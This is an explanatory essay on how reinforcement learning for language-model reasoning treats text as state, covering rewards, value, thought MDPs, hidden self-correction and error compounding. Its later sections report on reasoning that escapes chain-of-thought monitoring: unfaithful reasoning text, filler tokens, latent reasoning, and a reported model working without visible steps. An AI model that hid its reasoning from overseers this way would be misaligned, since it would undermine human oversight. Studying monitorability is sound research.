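# States and Errors in Language Model Reasoning Under Reinforcement Learning

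## What counts as a state when a language model reasons?

A large language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To produce an answer, it draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Models do better on hard questions when they first write out intermediate work, called a chain of thought. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) traces the surge of research on it to 2022, when chain-of-thought prompting showed that changing the prompt could produce step-by-step work without further training. Developers have since moved from prompting models to reason this way to training them to do it. The landmark systems, OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), both relied on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes solutions,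 a procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring text more probable.

Reinforcement learning describes any task in terms of states, the situations that require a choice. In a chain of thought, only the text changes, so the usual formulation treats the text as the state. This text is called the *prefix* and consists of the problem and all the reasoning written so far.

### The coat problem

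A coat costs 80 dollars. Its price rises by 25 per cent, and the new price then falls by 25 per cent. How much less does the coat cost than at the start?

A quarter of 80 is 20, so the rise takes the price to 100 dollars. A quarter of 100 is 25, so the fall takes it to 75. The coat costs 80 − 75 = 5 dollars less. (The percentages are equal, but the rise applies to 80 dollars and the fall to 100, so the price does not return to where it began.)

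A model that writes this solution in four steps passes through five states:

- $s_0$: the problem.
- $s_1$: the problem, then "After the rise the coat costs 100 dollars."
- $s_2$: all of $s_1$, then "25 per cent of 100 dollars is 25 dollars."
- $s_3$: all of $s_2$, then "So the coat now costs 75 dollars."
- $s_4$: all of $s_3$, then "That is 5 dollars less than at the start. Answer: 5."

The state $s_3$ is the text up to and including the sentence "The coat costs 75 dollars", not the fact itself.

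### Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical description of a task with successive choices is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a transition rule that gives the next state once an action is chosen, and a reward, which is a number that scores what happened. The policy is the rule for choosing actions, and it gives each action a probability in each state. The policy is not part of the MDP, because learning changes the policy while the task stays fixed.

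In symbols, $s$ is a state, $a$ an action, $p(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $r$ the reward and $\pi(a \mid s)$ the policy. Learning aims at a policy with a high expected *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much a later reward counts against an earlier one.

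The word "Markov" refers to a condition on the state. A state has the Markov property if it contains everything about the past that makes a difference to what comes next, so that knowing the earlier history as well would not improve any prediction:

$$\Pr(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \Pr(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t)$$

In the coat example, a state that recorded only the current price would fail this test. After the price fell, the state would be "75", which isn't enough to determine whether the answer "5" earns a reward, because that also depends on the starting price of 80. The full text passes because it still includes the 80.

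### One token at a time

Most current training uses what Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, treat as the default formulation, in which every token is a separate action. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ for the tokens that the model produces. Then

$$s_t = (x, y_1, \ldots, y_t), \qquad a_t = y_{t+1}, \qquad s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t).$$

The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The action is the next token, chosen from about 128,000 in Meta's Llama 3 models. The transition appends that token to the text, and the policy is the language model. An episode ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. The reward is zero at every token before the end.

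Transitions are deterministic because adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same next prefix. All the randomness comes from sampling the token from the policy. The Markov property holds automatically because the state contains the whole history, but this also makes the state grow with every token, so some researchers replace the full text with something more compact.

When a model's weights are fixed, the text so far is the whole state. A running model also holds a key-value cache, a large store of intermediate numbers that it uses at each new token, but the tokens determine those numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training system that depends on this. The system logs each token as soon as the model produces it. If a hardware failure destroys the cache, the system feeds the logged tokens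 back through the model to rebuild it, then continues from the same point. Restarting interrupted solutions from the beginning would waste computation and bias the training data towards short solutions, because those are more likely to finish before an interruption.

However, the developer partly decides what the text includes. In ordinary conversation, the DeepSeek-V4 models drop the reasoning from earlier turns when a new user message arrives, but in tasks with tool calls they keep all of it. So the state is the text the model currently has as input, which can be less than everything it has written. The transition to the next state can depend on outside systems too. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024) also train models to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. Once the model completes a command such as "go to desk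 1", the next state is the old text, the command and the simulator's reply, whereas the coat problem needs no such reply.

### Steps and whole answers

Single tokens are an awkward unit for reasoning because a fragment such as "After the rise the coat" is neither right nor wrong. The step-level formulation therefore takes a longer stretch of text as the action. *Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a coherent segment, such as a sentence or a paragraph, and in practice splits the output at blank lines. Other methods split after a fixed number of tokens, or where the model's next-token probabilities are spread out. Liu and colleagues criticise these methods for ignoring what the text means. The states $s_0$ to $s_4$ of the coat problem are step-level states, with about one sentence per step.

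Moving from tokens to steps changes nothing in the model. If a step $a$ consists of the tokens $u_1, \ldots, u_k$, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \pi(u_i \mid s, u_1, \ldots, u_{i-1})$$

Researchers use this level to score or search through partial solutions. In Wang and colleagues' work, for example, step-level beam search keeps $B$ partial solutions at a time, draws $B$ candidate next steps for each, and retains the $B$ most promising of the resulting $B^2$ candidates. This level also suits process reward models, which score individual steps or prefixes.

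The coarsest description treats the problem as the state and the whole answer as one action, which is rewarded immediately. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that a reward on the complete sequence reduces the task to a *contextual bandit*, a much simpler problem in which the learner sees a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward. On this view, the four steps about the coat are a single action, and the description no longer includes $s_1$, $s_2$ or $s_3$.

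The whole-answer view suits training that measures only the result. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, samples several answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe GRPO and its successors as treating the entire response as a single action. They consider this a limitation because every token then gets the same treatment. But it also means the trainer doesn't have to judge intermediate text, which would be considerable work in long conversations. Clay and colleagues estimate that a conversation of several turns can easily exceed 10,000 token-level actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in the best-known earlier successes of reinforcement learning.

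One variant, for conversations and tool use, treats each complete turn as one action. *SeeUPO* (2026) recommends it because the environment acts between turns, and a model of whole turns represents that exchange directly. The next state then depends on what the user or tool sends back, so the transition is no longer deterministic.

### Outcome rewards

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, call a single reward of this kind, given at the end of a full solution, the typical paradigm for training reasoning. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the usual mechanics for mathematics. The model writes its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked box. A program extracts the contents of the box and compares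 them with the reference answer:

$$r(s_T) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the extracted answer matches the reference,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s_T$ is the finished text. For the coat problem the program looks for a 5 and reads nothing else. For code, the matching procedure is to run the program that the model has written against a set of tests.

The discount factor $\gamma$ is almost always 1 in this setting. With a single reward $R$ at the end of $T$ tokens, the return from position $t$ is $\gamma^{T-t-1}R$. When $\gamma = 1$, this equals $R$ however long the solution is. Any smaller $\gamma$ would give a long correct solution a lower return than a short one. Yang and colleagues note that a smaller $\gamma$ could control length, but that hardly anyone has tried it.

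*DeepSeek-V4* describes how a large developer now combines rewards. DeepSeek first uses GRPO to train separate specialist models for different domains. Simple rules or test cases supply the reward when answers are easy to verify, and otherwise a language model grades the output against a written rubric. DeepSeek then trains one final model to imitate more than ten of these specialists on text the final model itself produces.

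An outcome reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but a model can learn from it only if some of its attempts succeed. Clay and colleagues showed this with an artificial task that rewarded models only for producing the exact text of a particular film quotation. A model that started with about a 3.5 per cent chance of producing it learned to do so reliably, after about 40 training steps without visible progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5 per cent never learned to.

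### Value and advantage

The reward scores finished solutions. To compare unfinished ones, reinforcement learning uses the *value* of a state, which is the expected return if the policy carries on from there. With a reward of 1 or 0 at the end and no discounting, the value is a probability:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(s_T) \mid s\right] = \Pr(\text{the final answer is correct} \mid s, \pi)$$

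The superscript matters. A value belongs to a prefix and a policy together, so the same half-finished solution can have a value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.3 for a weak one, and the figure shifts as training changes the model. (Definitions also vary a little. Wang and colleagues subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and the value in their equations is then no longer a plain probability.)

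Nobody can compute this probability exactly, because the number of possible continuations is far too large. The standard estimate comes from *rollouts*, complete continuations that the policy produces from the prefix to a final answer. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) writes it as a simple fraction: sample $N$ continuations, count the $K$ that succeed, and take

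$$\hat{V}^{\pi}(s) = K/N.$$

A rollout estimate of a prefix's value is unbiased but rough. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of about 5,000 intermediate states from about 1,000 mathematics problems and estimated each state's reference value from 20 rollouts. If the true value of a prefix is 0.6, an estimate from 20 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.11, and halving that error takes 80 rollouts.

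The *advantage* of an action is the amount by which it raises or lowers the value, compared with what the policy does on average from the same prefix. In general it is $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, where $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. For text this simplifies. Taking an action only appends it, and no reward arrives before the end, so $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is just the value of the longer prefix:

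$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = V^{\pi}(s') - V^{\pi}(s), \qquad s' = (s,a)$$

Suppose a small model solves the coat problem in 12 of 20 rollouts from the question alone, and in 18 of 20 when the text also includes "After the rise the coat costs 100 dollars." The estimated values are 0.6 and 0.9, so the estimated advantage of that sentence is 0.3. A remark that coats sell best in winter would be true but would probably have an advantage near zero. The probability-weighted average advantage of everything the policy might write next is exactly zero, because $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average, with the same weights, of the values of the possible next prefixes.

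### Three questions about a partial solution

The question "Is this solution going well?" can have at least three meanings, and papers on reasoning do not always specify which one they use.

**Is the latest step locally correct?** A step is locally correct if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming they are true. At $s_2$ the latest step is that 25 per cent of 100 dollars is 25 dollars, which is right. We can check this with one multiplication, without considering where the 100 came from.

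**Is everything written so far true?** Answering this means checking every step in the prefix, back to the problem. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines correctness as a label on prefixes, not on isolated steps. At $s_2$ the answer is again yes, because the coat did reach 100 dollars.

The value is the probability that the current policy will finish correctly from a given point in the text. It depends on the model that will continue the text as well as on the text, so estimating it requires rollouts or a trained estimator, and careful reading is not enough.

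The three answers can differ because a step can follow correctly from a false earlier step, and a policy may recover from a false prefix or fail to complete a true one.

As Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, some researchers use the term "process reward model" for a model that judges whether steps are correct, and others use it for one that estimates the chance of a correct final answer. A score of 0.7 at $s_2$ would be too low from the first kind of model, which should be nearly certain that 25 per cent of 100 is 25. The same score would be accurate from the second kind if the model writing the solution gets the coat problem right seven times in ten from that state.

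## How does this state differ from that of a robot?

In textbook reinforcement learning, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes it, an environment outside the agent produces the next state. A robot arm reaching for a cup is a good example. Its state includes the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the cup. A controller sends a command to the motors, and physics determines where the arm ends up.

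When a model works on the coat problem, nothing plays the part of physics, because the model's own sentence completes the next state. The table also includes chess, which resembles the arm in some respects and text in others. (A chess state is the board plus a few facts that the board does not show, such as whose turn it is.)

| | Robot arm reaching for a cup | Chess position | Reasoning prefix |
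|---|---|---|---|
| What produces the next state? | Physics | The rules, then the opponent's reply | Adding the new text to the old |
| Are transitions random? | Yes, motors and grips vary | A move has a certain effect, but the reply is uncertain | No |
| Does the state grow? | No | No | Yes, with every token |
| Can a situation recur? | Nearly, if the arm returns to the same pose | Yes | Never within a solution, seldom between solutions |
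| Can we copy it and restart? | Not with a physical arm | Yes | Yes |
| Does anything reject an illegal move? | Yes, the table stops the hand | Yes, the rules | No |
| Do errors have a measurable size? | Yes, in centimetres | Partly, in lost pieces or a worse engine score | No natural one |

### A missed cup and a wrong price

Suppose a robot arm reaches for a cup and stops 2 centimetres to the left of it. A camera shows the controller the size and direction of the error, so the controller moves the arm 2 centimetres to the right and checks again. If the arm is now 3 millimetres off, the controller corrects that in the same way. It can do this without information about why the arm missed, because each new command starts from the arm's actual position.

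Suppose a problem gives a starting price of 80 dollars, and the model writes "The new price is 90 dollars" when the correct figure is 100. Unlike a robot with a camera, the model has no sensor that could reveal the error. The mistake changes a few characters, and the resulting text is as valid a state as the correct text. The model can continue from it as usual, for example by calculating that 25 per cent of 90 dollars is 22.50 dollars. To find the mistake, the model has to recalculate from the original 80 dollars, and nothing in the set-up forces it to. Meanwhile, the incorrect sentence stays in the state, where every later step can use it as a premise.

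We can measure this error as 10 dollars only because the step contains a number, and a smaller numerical error isn't necessarily less harmful. A model that writes 99 instead of 100 and then calculates perfectly gets a difference of 5.75 dollars, which receives the same outcome reward of zero as the 12.50 dollars that follows from 90. If the model misreads "falls" as "rises", there is no numerical distance to measure. Counting changed characters is no better, since replacing "100 dollars" with "a hundred dollars" changes more characters than these errors do but doesn't change the mathematics.

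The closest equivalent to the size of an error in a language model's reasoning is the drop in value. If a small model finishes correctly in 12 of 20 rollouts from the question and in 2 of 20 after "The new price is 90 dollars", the estimated advantage of that sentence is −0.5. Chess programs score blunders similarly, because a bad move may not lose a piece for some time. But estimating the drop requires rollouts, the result depends on the model, and unlike the robot's 2-centimetre error, it doesn't show which way to correct.

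This is worse because a language model has no illegal moves. A robot arm can't pass through the table, and a chess program doesn't allow a rook to move diagonally. But a language model can follow any prefix with any token in its vocabulary, so it can write the false statement "25 per cent of 80 is 10". Developers can block certain tokens to enforce a format, such as a valid computer file, but a valid file can still contain wrong arithmetic.

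### Few states occur twice

A prefix grows with every token the model writes, whereas a robot arm has the same number of joints after an hour of work. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) points out that this growth requires a lot of computation. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, relates each new token to all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the reasoning roughly quadruples that part of the computation.

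Because the text only gets longer, no state can recur within a solution. A robot arm, by contrast, can go back to where it started, and a chess game can return to an earlier position. A model that writes "Let me start again" still has the failed attempt in its state. If it writes "The coat costs 100 dollars" twice, it is in a different state after each.

States seldom recur between solutions either. "After the rise the coat costs 100 dollars" and "The price goes up to 100 dollars" express the same mathematics, but they produce different prefixes and therefore different states. If the tokens of a 200-token solution have a geometric mean probability of 0.95, the model has a $0.95^{200}$ chance, or about 1 in 29,000, of generating that exact solution. Reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens, which makes an exact repeat even less likely.

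The simplest form of reinforcement learning, which keeps a table of states and averages the results for each, does not work for text because nearly every state would have only one result. Learning depends instead on the network applying what it learned from one wording to another, and nothing guarantees that it treats two equivalent wordings alike. The value of a prefix can change when only the phrasing does.

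On the other hand, anyone can copy a prefix exactly and restart from it as often as they like, whereas a laboratory can't put a physical arm, a cup and the spilled coffee back precisely as they were. The rollout estimates in the previous section are possible because all 20 rollouts from the sentence about 100 dollars start from the same input.

Wang and colleagues lacked this advantage in their household tasks. They had used beam search for mathematics but considered it inapplicable to these tasks because the method could not predict how the environment would respond. Instead, they sampled several candidate actions at each step and took the one with the highest estimated value.

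### Where the contrast weakens

Some of the properties that distinguish text from a robot's physical state are not unique to text. Engineers train many robots in simulators, which can save and reload a state as easily as a text editor can. Chess moves and turns of a Rubik's cube have fully determined effects, although Yang and colleagues describe deterministic transitions as a key distinction from typical reinforcement learning. Unlike text, chess and the cube do not have a state that grows without limit and accepts any continuation.

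Robots also make mistakes that nobody observes. The camera's view may not include what is behind the cup, and no camera shows how slippery the glass is. The controller has to estimate these things, and a wrong estimate can persist through many movements, much as a false price persists in a solution. The model working on the coat problem has the advantage that its input contains the entire state, but the input does not mark which of its sentences are true.

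Tools make a language model more like a robot. If the model sends 80 × 1.25 to a calculator, the result, 100, can contradict something the model wrote. But once a model can act on the world, copying its text no longer restores the situation. If the model has deleted a file, restarting from an earlier prefix leaves the file deleted.

### Thinking as an action

In pure reasoning, most of what a model writes affects nothing outside the text. With an outcome reward, the sentences about 100, 25 and 75 dollars receive no reward themselves. Why would training on reward alone lead a model to write them?

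Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, built a formal model to answer this. ("Model-free" means that the agent learns from rewards without learning to predict how its environment behaves.) Their *thought MDP* adds to an ordinary MDP a set of thought states, a set of thought actions, and a rule for how a thought action changes the thought state. Write $s$ for the environment state and $\tau$ for the thought state. At each moment the agent sees both and chooses one action:

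- An environment action $a$ leads from $(s, \tau)$ to $(s', \tau)$ and earns $r(s,a)$.
- A thought action $c$ leads from $(s, \tau)$ to $(s, \tau')$ and earns nothing.

Language fits this scheme if we divide the prefix in two. The environment state is the problem plus any text that counts as the answer, and the thought state $\tau$ is the text that the grader ignores. While the model works out the price of the coat, only $\tau$ changes. The environment state changes once the model begins to write its answer.

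Hanna and Corrado first prove something that seems to make the puzzle worse: an optimal policy never thinks. Suppose it did take $k$ thought actions in state $s$, reached thought state $\tilde\tau$ and then acted. The delay would discount everything that followed, so that

$$v(s,\tau) = \gamma^k\, v(s,\tilde\tau).$$

The agent could have taken the same environment action immediately and avoided the discount, so a policy that already has the right action available gains nothing by thinking first. The proof requires $\gamma < 1$. At $\gamma = 1$, the usual setting for language models, thinking does not reduce the return in this formula, so an optimal policy may think or not.

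Real policies start out far from optimal, and there the result changes. Consider policy iteration, a basic learning procedure that calculates the value of the current policy and then switches each state to the action that looks best. An environment action has the value $r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s',\tau)]$. A thought action has the value $\gamma\, v(s,\tau')$, because it earns no reward and leaves $s$ alone. If the current policy acts directly, the procedure will switch to a thought only when

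$$\gamma\, v(s,\tau') > v(s,\tau).$$

This means the existing policy must already do better from the new thought state than from the old one, by enough to outweigh the discount. The thought must also beat every direct action other than the current one. Reward can therefore produce thinking if the initial policy has an ability that the right thought will trigger, but not if every thought state leads to equally good behaviour.

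In one illustration, thinking helps an agent while it is learning and then becomes unnecessary. The agent stands on a line of ten positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Its initial policy walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent has learned to switch to the better thought state and then walk. After four rounds it acts directly when it is near the goal, and after ten it no longer thinks at any position.

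An agent that learns from samples also needs some early successes. Hanna and Corrado show that thinking can lower a bound on the difficulty of the task if $p_c\, p_1 > p_0$, where $p_0$ is roughly the chance of success without the thought, $p_1$ the chance of success after it, and $p_c$ the chance that the untrained policy has the thought. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time directly and 70 per cent of the time after written working would meet this condition if it wrote out working in one attempt out of ten, since $0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$, which exceeds 0.05.

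Hanna and Corrado then tested whether language models meet the condition on value. They had eleven open models add five four-digit numbers, with 1,000 prompts in each of two conditions. When the prompt contained only the problem, no model got more than 7.2 per cent right. When it also contained the running totals, accuracy ranged from 28.5 to 96.1 per cent. But the researchers had supplied correct totals, which left the model a single addition. The test therefore shows that a good thought state raises the value, but not how often these models would reach one unaided. They did not go on to train the models.

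In one experiment, agents on a small grid were rewarded only for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. Before this training, some had imitated a player who went to the lower right corner after the signal A and to the upper left after the signal B. Of these, the agents that could emit the signals themselves learned the task much faster than those that could not, although the signals had no effect on the grid. Agents that had not imitated the player never learned the task. A trained agent emitted A, walked to the first corner, emitted B and walked to the second.

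Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on models of three sizes in a mode meant to produce answers without thinking. As accuracy rose, the answers became longer and more reflective, and the models' internal activity moved towards the pattern of their thinking mode. In the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the shift in that direction was 56 per cent as large as the original gap between the modes.

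The theory assumes that the world does not change while the agent thinks. This is reasonable for text and board games. Hanna and Corrado name self-driving cars as a case where the assumption fails. It also fails for a robot arm reaching for a cup that is sliding off a table.

### Does the text describe the computation?

In a thought MDP, the thought state only has to lead the policy to better actions. It doesn't have to be true or even legible. We therefore can't assume that the words in a chain of thought describe how the model computes its next-token probabilities, even though the prefix determines those probabilities in a standard transformer with fixed weights.

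Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that reasoning text can carry a model's state without explaining how the model reaches its answer. They ask us to imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and before each reset the person may add one word to the board, so only the board carries information from one interval to the next. But the person could do several calculations mentally and write only the result, or use abbreviations that nobody else understands, so a visitor who read the board as an explanation could easily misunderstand how the person was solving the problem. Levy and colleagues add that "scratchpad" is a misleading name for reasoning text, because people use a scratchpad alongside their memory, whereas a model has no other way to carry information from one token to the next.

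They make the argument precise with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program that appends one term at a time needs the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 to produce 42, but the list doesn't contain the formula. A second program might write only some of the terms and recompute the others when it needed them. A third might add 10 to every number it wrote and subtract 10 when it read one back. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would still output the correct answer.

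In the coat problem, the sentence "After the rise the coat costs 100 dollars" also does not show whether the model added 20 to 80, multiplied 80 by 1.25 or reproduced the figure from a similar problem in its training data. The model can use the sentence in the next step whichever it did.

The Catalan example proves only that text *can* mislead in this way. As evidence that it does, Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which models disregarded details of their own reasoning, and others in which models learned to write irrelevant reasoning and still answered accurately. They also give a reason to expect some agreement between the words and the computation. Models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing, in which sentences usually follow from the meaning of earlier ones, and a private code would require extra work. When a model reads "90 dollars" and continues with "25 per cent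 of 90 is 22.50", the digits evidently function as ordinary digits. It is much less clear how far this extends to phrases such as "I need to reconsider this approach", and Levy and colleagues leave the question open.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) produced a mismatch between models' reasoning and their answers. Reasoning models usually write out their working and then give a separate final answer. For each problem, the researchers had GPT-5 write a partial solution ending in an arithmetic error. They placed it at the start of the tested model's working, let the model continue, and checked the conclusion of the working and the final answer separately.

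In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. The inserted text contained "3 + 4 = 6". The model continued from this error, found 10 eggs left and concluded that she earns 20 dollars. But it then gave 18 dollars as its final answer, which is correct.

Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models of different sizes from the DeepSeek-R1 family (labelled R1 in the table). The figures give the percentage of all cases in which the working was wrong but the final answer was right, on GSM8K (a collection of school-level word problems) and on new variants that GPT-5 wrote.

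| Model | No inserted error | Inserted error | Inserted error, question hidden | Inserted error, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.2 | 20.1 | 12.1 | 48.7 |
| R1-8B | 1.9 | 55.1 | 41.4 | 68.5 |
| R1-14B | 0.5 | 77.4 | 62.0 | 71.2 |
| R1-32B | 0.5 | 74.0 | 66.8 | 71.6 |

On harder competition problems, the R1 models did this in 41 to 58 per cent of cases. In the school-level cases, they openly corrected the inserted error less than 6 per cent of the time, while Qwen3-4B repaired it within its working 42.7 per cent of the time.

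The last two columns come from controls. The researchers used problems with new names and numbers to check whether the models had memorised the answers to a public test. The effect persisted, which is convincing evidence that they had not. To check whether the models ignore their working and solve the problem again in the final answer, the researchers removed the question and left only the corrupted working. Most of the recoveries remained.

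This second control is weaker than it looks. In the example that Phan and colleagues print, the corrupted working still contains the three eggs, the four eggs, the original 16 and the price. Those facts are enough to redo the sum, and the final answer shows it being redone (3 + 4 = 7, then 16 − 7 = 9, then 18 dollars). The correction is hidden only in that the model never writes that an earlier figure was wrong. A fresh calculation from the facts in the working would look the same.

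The researchers also averaged the models' internal activity during final answers that recovered from an inserted error, and subtracted the average for ordinary correct solutions. They call the resulting direction in the space of internal activity a critique vector. Adding it while Qwen3-4B worked on problems with inserted errors raised accuracy from 77 to nearly 90 per cent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50 per cent, so the direction has a causal effect on recovery. On ordinary benchmarks, adding it had a small and sometimes slightly negative effect.

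Phan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell recovered runs from ordinary ones, but it also labelled about two thirds of the unrecovered runs on GSM8K as recovered. This suggests that it partly detects the corrupted text itself, which raises doubt about what the direction represents. A new classifier, trained only on runs with inserted errors, was much better at separating the runs that recovered from those that did not. So something inside the models tracks recovery, but the evidence that it amounts to noticing a mistake is less direct.

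Without an inserted error, the mismatch almost disappears. Part of the reason is that these models seldom reach a wrong conclusion on such problems. Among the GSM8K solutions whose working did go wrong unprompted, the figures of Phan and colleagues imply that between 5 and 11 per cent still ended in a right answer. That is far below the rates for inserted errors. A slip such as 3 + 4 = 6 is one that the model would hardly make itself, and it may be correspondingly easy to override. (Other studies of recovery vary the kind of error and its position.)

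The experiment qualifies the comparison with the robot. A false sentence stays in the prefix, and later steps can use it as a premise, but the policy determines whether they do. The model carried the false sum through its working to reach 20 dollars, then left that result out of its final answer.

### Reasoning without words

If text can support a computation without describing it, even meaningless text might help. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, improved accuracy across several tasks and models. The benefit grew with the number of filler tokens, then levelled off and declined when the filler was very long. Earlier research had found no benefit when full stops replaced the reasoning of commercial models, so the ability may be fairly new.

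The dots can help because a transformer performs a round of computation at every position, whatever the token, and later positions can use the results. A row of dots therefore provides extra room for calculation, although it records nothing that a reader could check. "The coat problem plus 50 dots" is a different state from the bare problem and may have a higher value, even though the dots add no statement that could be true or false.

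Models can also do more than before without writing out their working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better next-token prediction before reinforcement learning.

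Changes to the architecture can move still more of the work out of the text. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, and GPT-6 Astra is reportedly one (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*). Latent chain-of-thought goes further. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes its reasoning steps as states in a continuous space that the model never converts into tokens. Halfway through the coat problem, such a model would hold the question and some lists of numbers, but no sentence about 100 dollars that anyone could check.

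## How does one mistake affect the steps that follow?

The simplest model of a long solution gives every step the same chance of being correct, whatever came before it, and treats a single wrong step as fatal. If $p$ is the chance that a step is correct, a solution of $t$ steps succeeds with probability

$$\Pr(\text{success after } t \text{ steps}) = p^t.$$

At $p = 0.99$, the four steps of the coat problem all come out right 96 per cent of the time, but 100 steps do so only 37 per cent of the time. To find the length at which success falls to a chosen level $s$, set $p^t = s$ and take logarithms, which gives $t \ln p = \ln s$. The horizon is therefore

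$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For $s = 0.5$, the horizon is about 69 steps when $p = 0.99$ and about 693 when $p = 0.999$. Near $p = 1$ it is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long.

### Is a long answer doomed?

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula to argue that language models that write one token at a time are "doomed". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his slide, in which $e$ is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. The Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces LeCun's post on the argument, where he adds that training can make $e$ smaller but cannot eliminate the problem.

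*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from the same algebra. Raising $p$ from 98.9 to 99.5 per cent increases the horizon from 64 steps to 128. A test of single steps would show a gain of only about half a percentage point, although the model could now complete tasks twice as long.

Both readings require the error rate to be constant and errors to be impossible to correct. On his slide, LeCun also assumes that errors are independent. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that he called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems meet the assumptions, especially systems that check their work with a verifier. At $e = 0.001$, an answer of 10,000 tokens would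 be correct about once in 22,000 attempts, yet reasoning models often solve problems with texts of that length, so either $e$ is far smaller or an assumption fails.

Independence matters less than it seems. Let $h_i$ be the probability that step $i$ is wrong given that all the earlier steps were right. Then, with no assumption of independence,

$$\Pr(\text{no error in } t \text{ steps}) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_t).$$

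This product shrinks exponentially if $h_i$ stays above some fixed level, but it may not if $h_i$ falls as the solution proceeds. The product doesn't depend on what the model does after its first error, because the flawless run has already ended.

Differences in difficulty between problems also slow the decline in success rate. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half its problems and has $p = 0.98$ on the rest, so its average step accuracy is 0.99. After 693 steps, the simple formula predicts a success rate of 0.1 per cent, but the true rate is 50 per cent.

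The assumption that errors are irreparable is the weakest. A text that contains "The new price is 90 dollars. No, 25 per cent of 80 is 20, so it is 100" can still end in the right answer. In fact no token before the final answer makes a correct answer impossible. It can only lower the value of the prefix. (The next section adds a chance of repair to the model.)

### After the first mistake

The simple formula also leaves out any effect of one mistake on the next. Researchers in imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's demonstrations, studied that effect long before language models could reason. The basic method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each state in the demonstrations. A car's training data may include thousands of examples of driving in the middle of a lane and none of driving with two wheels on the verge. *A Reduction of Imitation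 Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that the learner's first mistake can take it to states unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make further mistakes.

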